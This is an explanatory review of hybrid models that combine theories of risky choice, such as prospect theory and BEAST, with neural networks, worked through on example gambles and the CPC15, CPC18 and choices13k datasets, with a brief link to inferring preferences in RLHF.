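# Hybrid Models of Human Decisions: Combining Cognitive Theories with Neural Networks

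## Theories of risky choice and the ways of joining them to neural networks

A hybrid model of human choice combines a psychological or economic theory of how people decide with a component that learns from data, in recent work usually a neural network. The theory describes choice compactly, using a few meaningful quantities, such as how much more weight people give a loss than a gain of the same size. The network is flexible enough to capture regularities in people's choices that the theory leaves out. Researchers have built such models mainly to predict choices, but the models are also relevant to the harder problem of inferring what people want from what they choose.

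*Cognitive science as a source of forward and inverse models of human decisions* (Ho and Griffiths, 2021) distinguishes forward models from inverse models. A forward model predicts what a person will do from their beliefs and goals. An inverse model infers the beliefs and goals from what the person did. An inverse model needs a forward model, because inferring a goal from an action requires assumptions about how goals lead to actions. If those assumptions are wrong about people's mistakes, the inferred goals will be wrong too. For example, someone who turns down a bet with good odds may dread the loss or may have misjudged the odds. An observer who assumes that people choose without error will not consider the second explanation.

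Developers of AI systems face this problem when they train on human judgments. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people say which of two answers they prefer, and developers train a reward model, a program that scores answers, to match those preferences. *From Observation to Intervention* (2026) criticises such methods for assuming that people's choices reflect their true preferences, and asks whether behaviour alone can reveal bias. *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality* (2026) argues that learning rewards well depends on modelling how people actually decide, including their biases. Hybrid models are an obvious candidate because they predict well and the theory inside them has structural parameters, quantities with a meaning of their own, that might separate preference (what a person wants) from error (how the person's choices fail to serve it). But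 it is far from clear whether the parameters keep that meaning when they are combined with a network.

Most of the research concerns choices between gambles. A gamble is a set of possible payoffs, each with a probability. Gambles are artificial, but a few numbers describe them completely, participants can play them for real money, and the theories about them are exact enough to compute with.

### Expected utility and prospect theory

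In expected utility theory, a person gives each payoff a subjective value, weights it by its probability, and takes the gamble with the highest total:

EU = Σ pᵢ · u(xᵢ)

The xᵢ are the payoffs, the pᵢ are their stated probabilities, and u is the utility function, which turns a payoff into subjective value. If each additional dollar matters less to a person than the last, their utility function flattens out, so they may prefer a sure $50 to an even chance of $100. The theory uses the stated probabilities without adjusting them, so u alone represents the person's attitude to risk.

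People do not choose as expected utility theory predicts, even with practice. Tversky and Kahneman (1992), in *Advances in Prospect Theory*, gave 156 money managers two problems in which payoffs depended on the next day's change in the Dow-Jones index. In the first, 68% preferred a sure $25,000 to an option that paid $25,000 if the change was below 30 points, nothing if it was between 30 and 35, and $75,000 if it was above 35. The second problem was the same except that both options paid nothing if the change was below 30, and 77% chose the option that could pay $75,000. This alteration removes the same amount from both options, so under expected utility theory it cannot affect the choice. Yet 53% of the managers chose the sure $25,000 in the first problem and the chance of $75,000 in the second.

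Kahneman and Tversky had proposed prospect theory in 1979 to account for such patterns. Its formula looks much the same:

V = Σ π(pᵢ) · v(xᵢ)

Both functions have changed their character, though. The value function v, which takes the place of u, applies to gains and losses from a reference point (usually what the person has now) and not to total wealth. It flattens in both directions and is steeper for losses, which is loss aversion. The probability weighting function π turns each stated probability into the weight it gets in the choice. Tversky and Kahneman gave the two functions definite shapes in 1992, writing w for the weighting function:

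v(x) = x^0.88 for gains, and v(x) = −2.25 · (−x)^0.88 for losses

w(p) = p^γ / (p^γ + (1 − p)^γ)^(1/γ), with γ = 0.61 for gains and 0.69 for losses

With these estimates, a 1% chance of a gain gets a weight of about 0.055, more than five times the actual probability, and a 95% chance gets a weight of only 0.79. The estimates are medians from 25 graduate students, who each spent three one-hour sessions choosing between gambles and sure amounts. Tversky and Kahneman did not rely much on them. They warned that assuming a formula for the curves means testing the formula along with the theory. A network that can learn the curves could in principle remove this difficulty.

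The 1992 paper also changed how the weights work, and the result goes by the name of cumulative prospect theory. The 1979 version transforms each probability separately, and this leads to trouble when a gamble has many outcomes. By the 1992 curve, a 10% chance of winning 100 has a weight of 0.19. Break it into ten separate 1% chances of prizes just under 100, and the ten weights add up to 0.55, so that the formula strongly favours a gamble that is plainly worse. The original theory had to assume that people discard such options before they start weighing. The cumulative version gets rid of the problem by transforming the chance of doing *at least this well*:

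weight of a gain x = w⁺(chance of x or better) − w⁺(chance of strictly better than x)

The weights for losses are calculated the same way, using w⁻ and working up from the worst outcome. Tversky and Kahneman give the example of a die roll in which the player wins the number rolled in dollars if it is even and loses that amount if it is odd. The gains of 6, 4 and 2 each have a probability of 0.17. With the median parameters, their weights are roughly 0.24, 0.10 and 0.08, so the best outcome is weighted above its probability and the middling ones below theirs. For a gamble with a single gain and a single loss, no subtraction is needed, and each weight is w applied to the stated probability.

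All of these formulas say which gamble is better. They do not say how reliably people choose it, and people are not very reliable: when Tversky and Kahneman repeated six gambles in a later session, the amounts at which students valued the same gamble correlated at only 0.55 on average. Modellers therefore add a rule that turns values into probabilities. The usual one, for two options, is the logistic choice rule:

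P(choose A) = 1 / (1 + exp(−s · (V(A) − V(B))))

Here s is the response sensitivity. When s is large, the higher-valued option is chosen nearly every time, and as s approaches zero, the choice between the two options approaches 50/50. Ho and Griffiths omit s from the rule, which loses no generality if the utility function can take any scale.

### One gamble worked through

Take an even chance of winning 150 or losing 100, against the alternative of doing nothing. On average the gamble pays 25. The 1992 parameters give:

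- value of the gain: 150^0.88 ≈ 82.2, with weight w⁺(0.5) ≈ 0.421
- value of the loss: −2.25 × 100^0.88 ≈ −129.5, with weight w⁻(0.5) ≈ 0.454
- total: 0.421 × 82.2 − 0.454 × 129.5 ≈ −24.2

Doing nothing has a value of zero, so prospect theory predicts refusal. With a response sensitivity of 0.1, the logistic rule puts the chance of acceptance at 1 / (1 + exp(2.42)), or about 8%. Changing one assumption at a time shows how each affects this figure.

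| Assumptions | Value of the gamble | Response sensitivity | Predicted acceptance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expected value only | 25 | 0.1 | 92% |
| Prospect theory, 1992 parameters | −24.2 | 0.1 | 8% |
| The same, with loss aversion set to 1 | 8.5 | 0.1 | 70% |
| 1992 parameters, noisier choice | −24.2 | 0.01 | 44% |

Loss aversion is the main reason the model predicts refusal. If it is removed and the other curves are left unchanged, the model predicts acceptance. Structural parameters are attractive because they make it possible to trace a prediction to a cause, although the formula doesn't show whether that cause is an error or a preference. The 44% acceptance rate in the last row needs careful interpretation because it could reflect either near-indifference or strong loss aversion combined with noisy choice.

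The median parameters are also less precise than their two decimal places suggest. In the same 1992 experiment, the median student accepted an even chance of losing 100 once the possible gain reached 202, but the formula with the median parameters predicts acceptance only once the gain reaches about 274. The two figures can differ because medians of parameters taken one at a time need not reproduce the median choice. The loss-aversion parameter of 2.25 therefore summarizes one small experiment and is not a constant of human nature.

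Response sensitivity matters even more when the values are close. Brihaye, Chatterjee and colleagues (2025), in *Risk-aware Markov Decision Processes Using Cumulative Prospect Theory*, compare a 95% chance of winning 20 euros with a riskier bet that has a 51% chance of winning 50 euros, a 5% chance of breaking even and a 44% chance of losing 5 euros. The risky bet is worth more on average, 23.3 euros against 19, but they say most people take the safe one. Cumulative prospect theory also favours the safe bet, valuing it at 11.07 and the risky one at 10.19. With a sensitivity of 0.1, this small gap implies that only 52% of people choose the safe bet, while a sensitivity of 1 raises the share to 71%. The theory therefore correctly predicts which bet is more popular, but the share of people it predicts will choose that bet depends almost entirely on the sensitivity, s.

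### BEAST

Prospect theory began with four deviations from maximizing the average payoff. Psychologists have since documented many more, and some point in opposite directions. People tend to overweight rare events when they read about them, for instance, and to underweight them after watching a gamble play out many times. Erev, Ert and colleagues, in *From Anomalies to Forecasts*, collected fourteen such anomalies, reproduced them all in one experimental set-up, and proposed a single model for the lot: Best Estimate and Sampling Tools, or BEAST. It has no probability weighting function and no loss aversion parameter. A simulated chooser prefers A to B when

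[BEV(A) − BEV(B)] + [ST(A) − ST(B)] + e > 0

BEV is the best estimate of a gamble's expected value, and it equals the true average payoff when the probabilities are known. ST is the average of a few outcomes that the chooser imagines, and e is random noise, which drops out if one option is at least as good as the other in every respect. The psychological part of the model is how it generates the imagined outcomes. Each comes from one of four sampling tools, and each tool represents a tendency.

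Equal weighting treats all outcomes as equally likely, so a one-in-a-hundred prize comes to mind as often as any other outcome. Under sensitivity to payoff sign, the chooser considers only whether each payoff is a gain or a loss. A pessimistic chooser imagines the worst outcome of each option, unless neither option offers a gain or the two worst outcomes are close. The remaining tendency, to minimize immediate regret, uses an unbiased tool that draws from the true probabilities, or from remembered trials once the chooser has seen some results. Someone who relies on a handful of unbiased draws will tend to choose the option that pays more most of the time, even if its average payoff is lower.

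In an example from Erev and colleagues, a person chooses between 30 for sure and an even chance of 50 or −1. The best estimates of the two options' values are 30 and 24.5, which puts the sure thing 5.5 ahead. If the chooser imagines three outcomes of the gamble, 50, 50 and −1, their average is 33, so the sampling tools put the gamble 3 ahead. With a noise term of −2, the sum is 5.5 − 3 − 2 = 0.5, and the chooser takes the 30. Different draws could easily have reversed the choice.

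Under the same mechanism, whether a chooser refuses the 150/100 gamble depends on which outcome they imagine, whereas in prospect theory refusal follows from a stable weight on losses. The best estimate favours acceptance by 25. A chooser who pessimistically imagines a single outcome, the loss, adds −100 to this estimate and refuses, while one who happens to imagine winning adds 150 and accepts.

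Choosers become less likely to use the biased tools as they receive feedback. The probability of using one of the three biased tools is β / (β + 1 + t^θ), where t is the number of trials with feedback, β sets the chooser's initial tendency to bias, and θ sets how fast feedback reduces it. When β = 2, the probability is 2/3 before any feedback and 1/2 after one trial. To predict a population's choices, the model simulates thousands of choosers with different parameters and averages their choices.

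Researchers usually score such predictions by mean squared error (MSE), which is the squared difference between the predicted and observed proportions of people choosing an option, averaged over all problems. A lower MSE is better. A model that is always off by ten percentage points has an MSE of 0.01. Many papers multiply the MSE by 100, which would make it 1. BEAST had an MSE of 0.0098 on 60 new problems.

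BEAST predicts well, and cumulative prospect theory does markedly worse on similar material. Plonsky, Apel and colleagues (2019), in *Predicting human decisions with behavioral theories and machine learning*, compared the two on 48 held-out problems with stated probabilities and no feedback, the setting prospect theory was designed for. BEAST had a mean squared error of 0.0100, and the better of two versions of cumulative prospect theory had 0.0198. The comparison used average choice rates, so it does not settle which theory better describes any one person. BEAST is accurate but inelegant, and Erev and colleagues concede that they included some details of its tools to fit the data. Still, it is the theory usually combined with machine learning in this field. *Predicting Human Choice Between Textually Described Lotteries* (2025) lists several earlier hybrids that start from BEAST, and also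 starts from it.

### What the network adds

A neural network is a long formula with many adjustable numbers, called weights (unrelated to the decision weights above). Its inputs here are the payoffs and probabilities of two gambles, which pass through layers of simple units. Each unit multiplies its inputs by its weights, adds them up, and applies a fixed nonlinear function to the sum. The last layer gives the output, such as the predicted proportion of people who choose gamble A. Training uses many examples and repeatedly adjusts the weights in small steps to reduce the prediction error.

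With enough units, a network can approximate almost any pattern, including ones no psychologist has thought of. *Small Foundation Models of Human Cognition and Behaviour* (2026) describes how this has made networks useful as a benchmark for theories, because the gap between a network's predictions and a theory's shows where the theory could be improved. The same flexibility is a weakness when data are scarce. A network with thousands of weights trained on a hundred examples will learn chance features of those examples and then fail on new ones, which is called overfitting.

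For this reason, researchers are interested in training networks in two stages. Pretraining uses a more plentiful set of other examples. Fine-tuning then trains the same network on the smaller set of human choices, generally in small steps so that the network keeps most of what it has learned. In *Cognitive Model Priors for Predicting Human Decisions*, Bourgin, Peterson and colleagues (2019) used a theory of choice to generate the pretraining examples.

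### Three datasets

Three collections of human choices recur throughout this research. Two come from public competitions and the third from an online labour market.

The first Choice Prediction Competition, CPC15, has 150 problems. Erev and colleagues picked 30 of them to reproduce the fourteen anomalies and drew the other 120 at random from the same space. They published the results for the first 90 along with BEAST as the baseline, and used the last 60 as the test. Entrants had to submit their models before they saw the test results, which is a strong guard against overfitting. Twenty-five teams entered, three of them with variants of prospect theory, and the twelve best models were all variants of BEAST.

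The participants were students at the Hebrew University of Jerusalem and the Technion in Haifa. Each participant faced a given problem 25 times in a row, the first five times without feedback and the rest with full feedback, including what the other option would have paid. One trial, picked at random, was played for real money. In some problems, participants were not shown the probabilities for one of the options.

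CPC18 kept the design and enlarged the set to 270 problems. According to Plonsky and colleagues, who organized it, the 150 old problems and 60 new ones were available for training, and another 60 were used for testing. In some of the new problems, both gambles could have many outcomes, rather than just one of the gambles.

These numbers are tiny for machine learning, so Bourgin and colleagues collected a larger dataset, choices13k. It holds 242,879 judgments on 13,006 problems, which they drew at random from the problem space of CPC15. The participants were workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do short tasks for pay. Each received $0.75 plus a bonus of 10% of one randomly chosen reward.

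| | CPC15 | CPC18 | choices13k |
|---|---|---|---|
| Problems | 150 | 270, including all of CPC15 | 13,006 |
| Choosers | 446 students | students, 240 in each new experiment | 14,711 online workers |
| Setting | laboratory | laboratory | online |
| Trials per problem | 25 | 25 | 10 |

Thomas, Straub and colleagues (2024) report the head counts in *Modelling dataset bias in machine-learned theories of economic decision-making*. They also found that the online workers chose somewhat differently from the students.

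The choices13k dataset covers thousands of problems, but on average only 16 people faced each one, against 80 or more in CPC15. If the population is evenly divided on a problem and each person chooses once, the observed proportion among 16 people will typically miss the true one by 12 or 13 percentage points through chance alone. Among 80 people, it will typically miss by between 5 and 6. Several trials per person reduce these errors slightly. The data on any single problem in choices13k are therefore weak evidence, but the dataset is valuable because a network can average out the noise across thousands of similar problems.

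### Five ways to build a hybrid

The 150/100 gamble can show what each design does with its theory.

- The theory can be training data: a network learns to reproduce the theory's predicted acceptance rates for this gamble and thousands like it, and only afterwards meets human choices.
- It can be an input, in which case a learning algorithm receives the theory's predicted acceptance rate alongside the raw numbers 150, −100 and 0.5.
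- It can be the structure, so that the sum Σ π(pᵢ) · v(xᵢ) stays fixed and the network learns only the shapes of π and v.
- It can provide the parameters to estimate, with a network that puts out a figure such as 2.25 for loss aversion and leaves the theory's own formula to turn it into a prediction.
- Or it can be a base, where the theory's −24.2 stands and the network adds a neural residual, a learned correction for whatever the theory misses, before the logistic rule converts the sum into a probability.

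## Pretraining networks on choices simulated from a theory

A theory of choice can predict how people would respond to any number of gambles, including ones nobody has ever faced. Bourgin and colleagues used BEAST's predictions to make up for the shortage of human data. The weights that a network learns from these predictions, before it is trained on human data, are the cognitive model prior. The name comes from Bayesian statistics, in which a prior is what one believes before seeing the data, though here nobody writes the belief as a formula.

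### From BEAST to a trained network

Bourgin and colleagues drew about 100,000 problems from the space of possible CPC15 problems and 85,000 from the space of CPC18. They dropped duplicates, anything that overlapped with the competitions, and degenerate cases such as pairs of identical gambles. For each remaining problem, BEAST supplied a predicted proportion of people choosing gamble A. (For the CPC18 problems they used a revised version of the theory.)

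The network takes twelve numbers describing the two gambles and the block of trials, and passes them through three layers of 200, 275 and 100 units to a single output between 0 and 1. In the first stage of training, the target is always BEAST's prediction. The training data contain only problems and predicted choice rates, not the theory's inner workings, so any theory that makes numerical predictions could be used.

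The second stage replaces these targets with human choice rates. For CPC15 there are only 450 of them, from 90 problems in five blocks each. In its simplest form, a training step changes each weight like this:

new weight = old weight − η · (slope of the error with respect to that weight)

Here η is the learning rate, which Bourgin and colleagues set to 0.001 for ordinary training and 0.000001 for fine-tuning. Their training algorithm also rescales the slopes so that a weight moves by roughly η at each step. At the fine-tuning rate, ten thousand steps in the same direction would shift a weight by only about 0.01. The network therefore stays close to BEAST and departs from it mainly where the human data repeatedly shift the weights in the same direction. If people refuse the 150/100 gamble more often than BEAST predicts, that discrepancy alone barely changes the network, but the same discrepancy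 across many gambles with losses changes it more.

At a faster learning rate, a few hundred human examples could overwrite what the network had learned from a hundred thousand simulated ones, a problem known as catastrophic forgetting. Bourgin and colleagues found that the slow rate worked, though it isn't guaranteed to prevent forgetting, because small updates can add up to a large change if training continues for long enough.

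### Accuracy on the two competitions

| Model (MSE × 100) | CPC15 | CPC18 |
|---|---|---|
| Network trained only on human choices | 7.39 | – |
| BEAST | 0.99 | 0.70 |
| Competition winner | 0.88 | 0.57 |
| Best earlier ensemble, with inputs taken from BEAST | 0.70 | – |
| Network pretrained on BEAST, then fine-tuned | 0.53 | 0.48 |

An error of 7.39 means that the network without pretraining typically missed the observed choice rate by 27 percentage points, which is too inaccurate to be useful. Other standard algorithms also did poorly on the raw numbers, and the best of them scored 5.52. Pretraining on BEAST reduces the network's typical miss to about 7 points, compared with 10 for BEAST itself. So the network learned something from the human data that BEAST lacks, and it could do so from so few examples only because it had already learned the rest from BEAST.

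The improvement over BEAST on CPC18, from 0.70 to 0.48, is 31%. The paper reports it as 16%, but that figure matches the improvement over the competition winner, a set of decision trees that Bourgin and colleagues had entered themselves.

There is some reason to discount these scores. The competitors had to predict the test problems without seeing the answers, whereas the pretrained network was built after the organizers had published them, and Bourgin and colleagues chose its design after trying about 20,000 configurations. They warn that researchers end up tuning their models to any published test set. The test sets are also small. When they scored BEAST on random samples of 210 problems from choices13k, its error varied widely between samples. The gap between 7.39 and 0.53 is far too large to be due to chance in which problems were tested, but the gap between 0.57 and 0.48 could easily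 shrink on other problems.

### The prior's value as human data accumulate

Bourgin and colleagues used the choices13k dataset to measure how much human data the prior could replace. They set aside 20% of the problems for validation and trained networks on growing shares of the rest, with and without pretraining on BEAST. They repeated this with ten different splits.

| Share of the training problems | Approximate number | Reduction in MSE from the prior |
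|---|---|---|
| 1% | 104 | 0.023 (from 0.039 to 0.016) |
| 4% | 416 | 0.006 (from 0.020 to 0.0138) |
| 25% | 2,600 | 0.0009 |
| 50% | 5,200 | 0.0003 |
| 75% | 7,800 | 0.0002 |
| 100% | 10,400 | 0.00002 (from 0.00947 to 0.00945) |

The prior substitutes for data. The pretrained network did slightly better with about 400 human problems than a random forest, a standard algorithm built from many decision trees, did with the full set (an error of 0.0138 against 0.0141). With ten thousand problems, the prior no longer meaningfully improved accuracy, but training still took fewer passes through the data.

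A network pretrained on BEAST starts out more accurate because BEAST's predictions are closer to human behaviour than those of random weights. But a network trained without BEAST reaches the same accuracy once it has enough data, so the prior's success is no evidence that people draw mental samples in the way the theory describes. The training and validation data also came from the same pool of online workers, so the curve doesn't show how well either network would predict other people's choices.

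### What becomes of the theory's parameters

After pretraining, the effects of BEAST's β (initial bias) and θ (the effect of feedback) are spread over thousands of weights that can't be interpreted individually. Fine-tuning then changes these weights together. Suppose the tuned network predicts more refusals of the 150/100 gamble than BEAST did. The extra refusals might reflect more pessimistic sampling, greater sensitivity to the sign of a payoff, or something BEAST doesn't include, and there is no direct way to tell which from the weights. Bourgin and colleagues concede that their method gives up some of the theory's interpretability in exchange for predictive power, but they argue that an accurate network can help theorists find regularities they have missed.

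Researchers could fit prospect theory to the network's predictions to estimate loss aversion, but this would treat the network as another decision maker whose choices need explaining. The estimate could reflect either preference or error, just as it could if it came from a person.

A more promising idea is to compare the network before and after fine-tuning. *More accurate behavioral predictions with hybrid Bayesian-connectionist models* (Lake, Jagadish and Jiang, 2026) does this with the same two-stage recipe in experiments on how people learn concepts. In one of them, the number game, people see a few numbers from a hidden program and judge which others it would produce. The source theory is a Bayesian model that weighs 5,084 possible rules. Lake and colleagues trained a network on 100,000 simulated rounds, fine-tuned it on human answers to 178 sets of numbers, and tested it on 51 new sets.

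They then approximated the network's answers by a weighted mixture of a few of the original rules. Given 66 and 78, the Bayesian model assigns "multiples of 6" a probability of 0.53 and "even numbers" only 0.05. In the mixture that approximates the fine-tuned network, "even numbers" has a weight of 0.46, and people's answers also fit this simpler rule better. The mixture is a readable account of how people depart from the theory because it contains only the theory's own rules. For the same reason, as Lake and colleagues acknowledge, it could miss a rule that people use and the theory lacks. It also doesn't settle whether people prefer simple rules or fail to notice the complicated ones.

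The number game's Bayesian model is simple enough to fine-tune directly, so Lake and colleagues could also check how much of the gain required a network. When they let every rule have its own prior probability and its own arbitrary distribution over numbers, the model recovered about four-fifths of the network's advantage in predicting the held-out answers. Most of the gain was therefore possible within the theory's outward form, but the fine-tuned model had 518,569 free parameters and kept little of the original theory's simplicity.

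### Other ways to hold on to a theory, and other theories

Bourgin and colleagues suggested two refinements that they did not test. Both add a term to the quantity that fine-tuning minimizes:

error on human choices + λ · (error in reproducing BEAST's predictions)

error on human choices + λ · Σ (wᵢ − wᵢ⁰)²

The first method adds an auxiliary loss that keeps the network's predictions roughly in line with BEAST's while it learns from human data. The second penalizes each weight for moving away from wᵢ⁰, its value at the end of pretraining. In both, λ would set the strength of the prior explicitly, whereas in the published method that strength depends on a slow learning rate and the length of training. Neither method would restore β or θ. The auxiliary loss has the advantage of acting on predictions directly, since a small change in the weights can sometimes change a prediction a lot.

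They also asked whether the source theory has to be as elaborate as BEAST or whether expected utility or prospect theory would do. The answer determines how much work a theory needs before it is worth pretraining on. The question still seems to be open, since Lake and colleagues, writing seven years later, list the comparison of rival source theories as future work. In informal trials, they got better results from source models that allowed a wider range of hypotheses and contained less noise, perhaps because the network could learn the structure of the task first and people's lapses later. For one task, they pretrained with no noise at all, although the best published Bayesian model treated about half of the labels as random. If the same holds for gambles, the theory that predicts choices best on its own may not be the best one to pretrain on, so BEAST's better record as a predictor doesn't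 settle the question.

*Predicting Human Choice Between Textually Described Lotteries* later tested BEAST as a source of training data and found no benefit. The paper studies gambles described in words without numbers, and its main model is OpenAI's large language model GPT-4o. Fine-tuned on 900 such problems, GPT-4o had an MSE of 0.0121 on 100 new ones. Adding 20,000 numerical problems labelled by BEAST left the error almost unchanged at 0.0123, while adding fewer than a thousand numerical problems with real human choices reduced it to 0.0110. With only 100 test problems, these differences are uncertain. Still, a language model already trained on a great deal of human writing may have little to gain from BEAST, whose predictions are also based on exact numbers that people reading these descriptions never saw.

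### Arithmetic as the source

Pretraining can supply a prior without using a theory of human choice. In *Language Models Trained to Do Arithmetic Predict Human Risky and Intertemporal Choice*, Zhu, Yan and Griffiths (2024) pretrained a small language model, Arithmetic-GPT, on the calculations a perfectly rational chooser would need to do. The model has about 10 million parameters and was trained on a million equations such as 0.5 × 100 = 50, most of which added or subtracted two such products. The training data included no human choices and no ordinary text.

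In one version of the training data, the numbers follow realistic frequencies. Payoffs are distributed like debits from British bank accounts, where small sums are far more common than large ones. Probabilities follow how often English phrases for likelihood are used, and they cluster near 0 and 1. After training, Zhu and colleagues froze the weights and gave the model the expected-value calculation for each gamble and for the difference between them. They recorded the model's internal activity, a list of 320 numbers for each calculation, and fitted a logistic regression from these numbers to human choice rates. The regression was the only part fitted to human choices.

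| Variance in human choices explained | choices13k | CPC18 |
|---|---|---|
| Difference in expected value | 31.6% | 43.9% |
| Prospect theory | 51.5% | 54.2% |
| Arithmetic-GPT, untrained | 21.0% | 28.4% |
| Arithmetic-GPT, realistic numbers but scrambled answers | 61.4% | 33.8% |
| Arithmetic-GPT, realistic numbers | 70.8% | 65.5% |
| Network trained directly on the human choices | 82.7% | 97.8% |

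These figures exclude trials with feedback. They measure fit, and a regression on 960 numbers is much more flexible than prospect theory, which has few parameters. The network in the last row is flexible enough to explain 97.8% of the variance, but it has probably memorized much of this small dataset, given how badly a network without pretraining did on new CPC15 problems. The comparisons between versions of Arithmetic-GPT are more informative, because each uses the same regression. Correct arithmetic clearly helps, but realistic frequencies help only a little, since evenly spread numbers gave 69.3% and 63.2%.

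The frequencies have a larger effect on the model's internal activity. Zhu and colleagues reduced the activity for each probability and each payoff to a single number and plotted the results. With realistic training data, the curves resembled those of prospect theory, with a best-fitting γ of 0.58, value exponents of 0.42 for gains and 0.45 for losses, and a loss aversion of 1.4. They describe this as a quantitative match with human values. That is fair for γ, which Tversky and Kahneman estimated at 0.61 for gains, but the value curve bends much more than theirs, which had an exponent of 0.88, and the loss aversion is well below their 2.25.

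Arithmetic-GPT has nothing to win or lose and was trained only to continue equations correctly, yet a curve fitted to its activity is steeper for losses than for gains, roughly as it is for people. Zhu and colleagues take this as support for the idea that people's departures from rational choice are largely errors of computation rather than preferences. The support is weak, because similar curves can have different causes in a network and in a person. But the result does show that a loss-aversion parameter can be above 1 in a system that doesn't dislike losing.

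### Models tuned on large collections of experiments

Another approach starts with a language model trained on ordinary text and fine-tunes it on human behaviour from many kinds of experiment. *A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition* (2025) introduced the best-known example, Centaur. It is a version of the 70-billion-parameter language model Llama 3.1, fine-tuned on Psych-101, which contains more than 10 million choices by over 60,000 people in 160 experiments, all written out as text. The model's prior knowledge comes from its original training text, which nobody chose for its psychological content. *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS* (2026) objects that one cannot interpret such a model's performance without examining its training data closely.

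Most of Centaur's 70 billion parameters are unnecessary for predicting new participants in familiar experiments. *Small Foundation Models of Human Cognition and Behaviour* reports on fourteen smaller models fine-tuned on the same collection. The score is the average of −ln(p), where p is the probability the model gave to the person's actual choice. Lower is better, and guessing between two options scores 0.69. Fine-tuning improved a 0.6-billion-parameter model's score from 0.731 to 0.528. Increasing the size to 14 billion parameters lowered the score by only another 0.019. With enough adjustable weights during fine-tuning, the 0.6-billion-parameter model matched Centaur.

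The starting point mattered much more on eighteen experiments from outside the collection. Before fine-tuning, a tenfold larger Qwen3 model scored 0.062 better on Psych-101 and 0.118 better on the new experiments. After fine-tuning, its advantage fell to 0.014 on Psych-101 but was still 0.104 on the new experiments. The drop on Psych-101 resembles the learning curve for BEAST, in that prior knowledge becomes less useful within the range of the human data as the data grow. Outside that range, prior knowledge stayed mostly as useful as before, and only three of the fourteen tuned models did better than the best model without behavioural tuning.

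Critics had suspected that these models merely continue patterns in a participant's earlier responses. *Small Foundation Models of Human Cognition and Behaviour* reports that the models performed worse than chance on average when the content of the stimuli and feedback was blanked out, which counts against this as a general explanation. But Nick Oh and Fernand Gobet, who wrote the paper, regard the models as benchmarks for theories, not as theories themselves.

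Binz and Schulz (2026), in *A small cognitive core explains human behavior at scale*, built psychology into the design of the network. Their model, CORE, has 452,608 parameters and was not pretrained on text. Its layers of associative memory store prediction errors and gradually forget, all established ideas in the study of learning. Trained on about 7 million choices, CORE predicted held-out choices better than Centaur in 47 of 62 studies, although Centaur was tuned on an earlier collection that may not have included some of those studies. In simulations, CORE also reproduced 9 of 13 known effects in choices involving risk or delay. It did not reproduce people's tendency to take fewer risks in a context that encourages loss aversion than in one that encourages seeking gains.

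Binz and Schulz say that CORE's principles are interpretable but its computations are not. They can remove forgetting from the model and measure how much worse it predicts, which can't be done with β in a network pretrained on BEAST. But the rules for what to store and how fast to forget are learned weights, and no number in CORE measures how much a particular person dislikes losing.

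## Giving a learning algorithm the theory's predictions as inputs

Pretraining encodes BEAST in a network's weights, from which its parameters can't be recovered. A simpler design keeps the theory separate from the learning algorithm. For each problem, the modeller runs BEAST unchanged and gives the algorithm BEAST's predicted choice rate as an input, along with the payoffs and probabilities. The algorithm then learns from human choices how to adjust that prediction.

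In their report on CPC18, Plonsky and colleagues distinguish two kinds of input that a theory can supply. A behavioural insight is a single tendency coded as a number, such as the difference between the two gambles' worst outcomes. A behavioural foresight is the numerical prediction of a whole theory, which combines several tendencies in a fixed way.

Plonsky and colleagues cite a 1972 study that gave some reason to expect foresights to be useless. In it, the psychologist H. J. Einhorn asked pathologists to identify important features in biopsy slides and to predict how long each patient would live. A statistical formula based on the features alone was far more accurate than the pathologists' predictions, and adding those predictions to the formula did not always help. Theorists may likewise be better at identifying important features than at combining them into a prediction, in which case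 a learning algorithm needs only their insights.

### Psychological Forest

*Psychological Forest* (Plonsky, Erev and colleagues, 2017) divides BEAST into six mechanisms and represents them with thirteen features. The table gives the features' values for the 150/100 gamble when the alternative is doing nothing. The last column shows the algorithm's error on the CPC15 test problems when it lacks that mechanism's features. With all thirteen features, the error is 0.98.

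| Mechanism | What the features measure | Values for the 150/100 gamble | MSE × 100 without them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expected value | Difference in estimated expected value, before and after feedback | 25, 25 | 1.68 |
| Immediate regret | Chance that the gamble pays more than the alternative, minus the chance that it pays less, before and after feedback | 0, 0 | 1.55 |
| Equal weighting | The same two comparisons, with all outcomes equally likely | 25, 0 | 1.04 |
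| Payoff sign | The same comparisons, with each payoff reduced to its sign | 0, 0, 0 | 1.11 |
| Pessimism | Difference between the worst outcomes, sign of the best available outcome, ratio of the worst outcomes | −100, 1, 0 | 1.04 |
| Dominance | Whether one option is at least as good in every respect | 0 | 0.94 |

If the participant does not know the gamble's probabilities, the first feature becomes the average of three numbers, minus the value of the alternative. The numbers are the gamble's worst outcome, its mean payoff if all outcomes are equally likely, and the alternative's expected value. For this gamble, the feature is (−100 + 25 + 0) / 3 − 0 = −25, so hiding the probabilities changes an apparent advantage of 25 into a disadvantage of 25.

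The learning algorithm is a random forest. Each tree sorts problems by yes-or-no tests, such as whether the difference in expected value exceeds 3, and predicts the average choice rate of the training problems that end up in the same group. The forest averages the predictions of many trees, each trained on a random part of the data. Plonsky and colleagues trained the forest on the 90 public problems of CPC15 and tested it on the other 60.

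| Inputs to the forest | MSE × 100 |
|---|---|
| Raw description of the problem | 6.13 |
| The same, plus differences in expected value, spread, worst outcome and best outcome | 1.42 |
| The thirteen psychological features only | 0.98 |
| All of the above | 0.87 |
| All of the above, plus BEAST's prediction | 0.70 |

Most of the improvement comes from four simple comparisons that require little knowledge of psychology. Ninety problems are too few for a forest to learn to multiply payoffs by probabilities. With the thirteen features, the forest performed about as well as BEAST, which scored 0.99, but only the version that also had BEAST's own prediction did significantly better than BEAST. So BEAST's way of combining its mechanisms added information that the forest could not learn from the features alone. The choice of algorithm also mattered, since small neural networks with default settings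 never scored below 1.62 with any of these feature sets.

Plonsky and colleagues conclude from the errors in the last column of the first table that people respond mainly to expected value and to the chance of getting the better payoff. This describes the average problem reasonably well but can mislead about a particular one. Pessimism looks almost dispensable in the table, but the difference of −100 between the worst outcomes is the only feature that favors refusing the 150/100 gamble. The features also overlap, so the forest can partly make up for a missing mechanism by using the others.

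### The CPC18 contest

Of the 46 teams that registered for CPC18, 20 submitted a model in time. Seven of the 20 models were hybrids, and all of them used insights together with the predictions of BEAST or a close variant. The organizers had published Psychological Forest and its code as a baseline, and several entries modified it, so this agreement is weaker evidence for the design than it seems.

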